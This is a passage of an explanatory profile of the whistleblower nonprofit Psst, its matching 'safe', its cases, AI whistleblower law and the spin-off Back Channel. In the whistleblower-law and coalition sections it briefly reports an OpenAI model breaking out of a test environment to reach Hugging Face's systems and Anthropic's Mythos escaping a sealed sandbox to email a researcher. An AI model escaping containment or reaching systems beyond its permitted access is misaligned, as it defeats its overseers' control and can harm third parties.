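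Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five servers with a quorum of three, and they wait for two matching reports.

- In March an accountant files a report under "Company Y, fraud". Each server stores one fragment and counts one report, so none of the honest servers releases anything.
- One server is faulty and sends Psst its fragment early. Psst needs two more and can read nothing.
- In June a salesperson at the same company files a report, also under "Company Y, fraud". The four honest servers now count two reports and send Psst their fragments of both. Psst needs only three fragments of each, so it can rebuild them without the faulty server, and it then decrypts them with its private key.

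If the salesperson had chosen "consumer protection" instead, both reports would have stayed sealed.

Unlike with the existing safe, no single party could read an unmatched report. A hacker who broke into three of the servers could rebuild the encrypted report but couldn't decrypt it without the key. Psst would have the key but too few fragments, so a court order against Psst alone would not be enough to reveal the report. After a match, Psst would hold readable reports, and an opponent could try to obtain them, as with the existing safe.

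Automatic matching would not stop an employer from planting a report. A loyal employee could file one under a likely heading and wait to see whether Psst's lawyers called about a match. The lawyers would read both reports first and might spot the trick. They would not name the other depositor, but the employer could still learn that someone else had reported. The lab also prototyped ways for depositors to prove that they belong to an organisation without identifying themselves, which would keep out most outsiders but not a loyal employee.

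The lab also explored secure hardware, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the server's owner cannot inspect. Depositors could check that it was running the right matching program before sending anything. But they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws.

Psst does not seem to have deployed any of these prototypes. In June 2026 it was advertising a roughly three-month contract for an engineer to build the next version of the safe using secure hardware. In early December 2026 Psst's *Safe* page still described "encrypted pattern recognition" as a feature of upcoming versions. For now, people can ask for a lawyer immediately or wait for a match, and Psst's lawyers almost certainly do the matching by hand.

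### How much people have used it

Gibson told GIJN that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 submissions to the safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled an anonymous colleague's, though Gibson could not give details. She hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year. No later count seems to be public.

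One known match is not surprising with so few deposits, because matching depends heavily on how many people use the safe. Suppose ten people at a company share a concern, and each independently has a 5% chance of depositing it. The chance that at least two do is about 9%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of a match rises to about 62%. These percentages are made up, but the example illustrates why information escrow may achieve little until a fair share of a company's worried employees know about it. While a report sits unmatched, it helps nobody, and the problem it describes may be getting worse.

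MacGann, who sits on Psst's board, told GIJN that Psst was already solving the first-mover problem. The published figures do not yet support a claim that strong, but they do show demand for free, confidential legal advice, which is useful even if the matching never works well.

### The cases

None of Psst's three best-known cases seems to have begun with a match in the safe. Two of them were public before it opened.

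The first concerned Microsoft. In September 2024 Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic that the company was selling AI tools to fossil fuel companies while promising to be carbon negative by 2030, a story she discussed in Marketplace's *How Big Tech is courting Big Oil* (2024). According to Psst's *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI*, Psst helped one of her sources, Holly Alpine, a former sustainability programme manager at Microsoft. Gibson has said that a group of former employees was involved, which made it hard for Microsoft to trace the information to any one of them. Alpine, however, spoke under her own name.

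These workers did not need Psst to find one another, because Microsoft employees concerned about the climate had organised years earlier. In Fortune (2024), a co-founder of their group credited it with helping to strengthen the company's environmental pledges. Hao's article also came out in the month Psst was founded, so much of the work must have been done earlier. Psst can claim to have supported a source, but the employees ran the campaign and Hao did the investigation.

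Microsoft has defended the contracts. Drilled reported that at a staff meeting in September 2019, an employee asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether it was ethical to help oil companies extract more fossil fuel. Nadella stressed that those companies were investing in the energy transition. According to Futurism, a spokesperson told The Atlantic in 2024 that Microsoft had not committed to a timeline for cutting ties with its oil clients.

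The second case, about the wedding website The Knot, began with an essay that Davidson, LaFera and Elley published at Lioness, *Behind its pretty facade, wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*. Psst later reposted it as *Wedding site The Knot hides a dark side*. The three had each sold advertising at The Knot for about two decades. They wrote that after a relaunch in 2015 many advertisements ran in the wrong place or vanished, and that managers often restored them without telling the clients. They also alleged that executives had junior staff move premium advertisements to less valuable pages after clients had signed.

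Jones points out that companies still need sound internal channels, so that employees with concerns do not have to become whistleblowers. The Knot had a whistleblower hotline, but by the women's account, two of them called it and wrote to the board, and nobody answered. They then sent almost the same letter without the words "illegal" and "SEC" (the federal securities regulator), and the company opened an inquiry they considered a sham.

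The Knot Worldwide, the current owner, replied that the executives concerned had worked for its predecessor, XO Group, and had since left. It said an outside law firm had found XO Group's financial reporting accurate in all material respects and the claims of widespread misconduct unfounded. Federal regulators had taken no enforcement action over the allegations.

On 28 March 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the company, and three days later The New Yorker published an investigation. The magazine had spoken to more than 70 current and former employees and obtained records of over 200 complaints to the FTC, according to PetaPixel's *The Knot Accused of Selling ‘Fake’ Leads to Wedding Photographers* (2025). Grassley later asked the FTC to investigate, and said nearly 200 vendors had complained to his office. News 5 Cleveland reported that the company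 denied the allegations. The AIWI directory lists the three women's essay among the past cases of Psst's team. Scorah is the most likely link between the two organisations, but it is unclear how much of the work on this case she did.

Gibson led the third case (Psst, 2026), that of Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security. He accused WhatsApp's owner, Meta, of ignoring serious security flaws. Psst advised him on how to disclose this and helped him find an employment lawyer at no cost to him. He sued Meta in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), Baig said Meta fired him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg he had gone to the SEC, and that the stated reason, poor performance, was a pretext.

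In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge granted Meta's request to dismiss the suit. She found that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The law he relied on, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, mainly fraud. His complaint concerned possible breaches of an FTC order, according to Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026). The judge did not decide whether WhatsApp was secure, and she dismissed the case without prejudice, so Baig could try again. But his complaint did not qualify for protection even though he had a senior job, free advice and a lawyer. Psst's clients whose concerns involve no breach of the law would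 probably find it even harder to qualify.

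## Her views on AI companies, and Back Channel

### The "playbook"

Baig's dispute with Meta over why it fired him fits a pattern that Scorah thinks is common. In Turk's *Shared Secrets* (2025), a WIRED article about Psst, Scorah said that powerful entities seem to reuse "a sort of playbook". When someone exposes them, they try to discredit that person, and then "people in your community may ostracize you". She noticed the parallels while working at Lioness.

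Her time as a Witness mainly supports the part about isolation, though most of that isolation came before she published anything. She has not described a public campaign against her, although the label "apostate" discredits former members in advance. Her evidence about discrediting comes more from the conduct of companies such as Blue Origin, which gave conflicting reasons for dismissing Alexandra Abrams.

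Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is discrediting a critic unfairly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the decision. Scorah has also mostly met people who sought help because they feared retaliation, so she would see the pattern often even if many companies treated critics fairly.

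The comparison is weakest on isolation. No company can instruct an employee's relatives to shun her. Colleagues may stop calling because they fear for their own jobs, but her other relationships can survive. A company's power over her is mostly legal and financial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Publicity can change a company's behavior, and a law can give a dismissed engineer her job back, but neither would have made Scorah's relatives speak to her.

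### The OpenAI letter

In April 2025 Gibson signed *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. She signed as an individual, with Psst as her affiliation, while two other organisations signed in their own names. Scorah did not sign, so the letter is evidence of Gibson's views rather than Scorah's.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit in control. It now wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The corporation would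 run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The signatories, ten of whom had worked at OpenAI, worried mainly about who could enforce its mission. The nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put that mission ahead of profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. The new corporation's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue over how they did so. The signatories argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because the money could not buy it the same influence over AGI.

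OpenAI argued that investors wanted a simpler structure and that its rivals could offer staff and investors ordinary shares. The signatories replied that OpenAI had knowingly accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose to be a nonprofit. They also doubted that humanity would benefit if OpenAI beat its rivals to AGI, citing, among other reasons, the restrictive agreements it had imposed on departing employees.

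OpenAI then revised the plan. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the nonprofit's board could fire the new corporation's directors. But the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests for shares, and it seemed likely to have access to the technology rather than own it. In August 2025 Encode, an advocacy group whose staff had signed the April letter, publicised another open letter and noted that critics still found the plans opaque.

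OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, but investors' profits were no longer capped. The signatories failed to stop the restructuring but got part of what they wanted. How much their letter contributed is unclear, because OpenAI faced several pressures, including a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

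### Whistleblower law for AI workers

Scorah has said little about particular laws. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Scorah and Petras wrote that disclosures "lose teeth" because few laws back whistleblowers up. They did not mention the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal proposal to change this. Gibson has addressed the problem more directly. At an event covered in the Whistleblowers Blog's *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*, she asked how workers could know they were covered "if nothing is currently illegal in AI".

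Senator Grassley introduced the Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and employers could not use contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. According to Grassley's announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and compensation.

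A recent incident illustrates what the Act would add. During cybersecurity tests, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government, because the warning might not have concerned any of the specific kinds of wrongdoing the law covers.

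Existing protection is patchy. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already uses the "substantial and specific" standard, but it covers only government employees. Workers at private companies usually have to rely on laws about particular offences, as Baig did. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York also protects some other reports.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier AI companies. But Sayidali and colleagues say it protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who thought a chatbot was harming a few teenagers would have trouble meeting that threshold.

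Grassley's bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day he introduced it. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored it. However, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to back it.

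In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one.

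No federal whistleblower law written for AI workers seems to have passed by early December. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the main federal bills on frontier AI as proposals. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The argument for a coalition

Scorah and Petras devoted most of their article to how the AI company Anthropic handled Mythos, a model it had not yet released to the public. Anthropic judged that the model's abilities created serious cybersecurity risks. It set up Project Glasswing, which brought together twelve large technology and finance companies and about forty other organisations to prepare. Scorah and Petras praised the decision to warn others, and thought more than one rival would probably have just released the model. They criticised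 Anthropic for including no union, civil society group or organisation that works to hold AI companies accountable.

They considered the objection that a cybersecurity problem needs a cybersecurity response. They answered that attacks on this scale would have social and democratic consequences, which accountability groups exist to address. This is reasonable, but they did not say what such a group would have done in the meetings. Technology companies can repair their own software, while a union could have asked who would bear the cost of a failure or pressed Anthropic to delay the release. That might have called for a separate meeting.

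Scorah and Petras blamed the groups' absence partly on the groups' own weakness, since the field is new, fragmented and short of money. They also wrote that whistleblowers' recent disclosures "have not put any meaningful brakes on AI development". This is a notable concession from two founders of Psst, but slowing a whole industry is a lot to expect of disclosures. Many whistleblowers aim to expose a particular wrong, and Kokotajlo's stand did make OpenAI back down over its exit agreements.

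They proposed that funders pool their money for joint projects, instead of making small organisations compete for it. They wanted civil society to combine its best ideas in one plan for policymakers, journalists and the public, much as Project 2025 did for American conservatives. They also called for secure channels between AI workers and people who could act on their concerns, such as state attorneys general, journalists and lawyers. Workers who left an AI company could then do more than publish a resignation letter.

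The single plan may be the hardest of these to achieve. Project 2025's contributors belonged to one political movement and hoped a sympathetic president would carry out their ideas. Some people who want to hold AI companies accountable mainly fear human extinction, while others think such fears distract from discrimination and lost jobs. Scorah and Petras accept that coalition members will disagree, but somebody would still have to decide whose priorities came first.

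Scorah does not seem to have taken a position on catastrophic risk. The article mentions researchers who have tried to slow AI "before something catastrophic occurs", and it calls for "red lines" without saying where they should be. It mainly discusses harms to infrastructure, elections, jobs and people whose languages AI systems handle badly. It opens with Mythos escaping a sealed test environment and emailing a researcher, but it does not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Her other comments on technology companies are mostly about making disclosure safer. In 2025, for example, she told CJR that Psst's matching lets people contribute "without having to take it all on their shoulders".

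### The move from Psst

Scorah most likely moved to Back Channel in the first months of 2026. An advertisement for a Psst legal fellowship with a 1 February deadline still described her and Petras as directors. On 27 February Psst announced that Gibson would be its new executive director. The announcement named Scorah and Petras as founders but mentioned no current role for either.

Back Channel had a website by 17 April. In their article five days later, Scorah and Petras described themselves as its co-founders and as having previously worked at a whistleblower nonprofit. Scorah's contributor page at Tech Policy Press also lists Psst as previous work.

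However, Psst still listed her as a director in June. This may have been an oversight, since the same page listed a board member's first book as due in 2025. But Psst had updated other parts of the page, adding a summer 2026 fellow and Gibson's new title, so Scorah may have kept a formal role. Neither Psst's announcement nor Scorah and Petras's article gave a reason for the change.

### What Back Channel plans to do

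The founders of Back Channel believe that accountability groups, funders and concerned AI workers are too isolated from one another. As a result, groups duplicate work, and a researcher with a theory about an AI company has no way to find the insider who could test it. Psst tries to connect insiders with similar concerns. Back Channel would also connect them with outside organisations, and those organisations with one another.

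Its main project is the AI Accountability Codex, a knowledge base that members would build together and search using AI. A group planning a study could check whether someone had already done it, and a funder could look for neglected problems. The Codex is also meant to identify projects that no organisation would have thought of alone.

A second service, itself called Back Channel, would arrange private introductions. For example, if a researcher suspected that a company had cut short its safety tests before a launch, Back Channel might introduce the researcher to a former tester who could say whether this was true. The third, Change Channel, would help funders find projects that need several organisations and match them with suitable grantees.

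Private introductions carry the most risk for insiders. Back Channel says they will be secure, but it does not explain on its website how it will check people's identities or protect its records of who has asked to meet whom. A company could send someone posing as a researcher to find out which employees were talking. Even if the researcher is genuine, attorney-client privilege would not normally cover the conversation, so an insider might be wise to see a lawyer first, as Psst's clients can.

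The Codex will be most useful once many groups have contributed, but the first to join will find little in it. Groups that compete for the same grants also have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves. Funders could help by paying for joint projects, as Change Channel intends, but they would have to commit money before they knew whether the Codex was useful.

In April 2026 Back Channel described its coalition as "now forming" and invited early members to help shape the Codex. It named no member organisations or funders and listed no completed introductions or grants. No results seem to have become public since.
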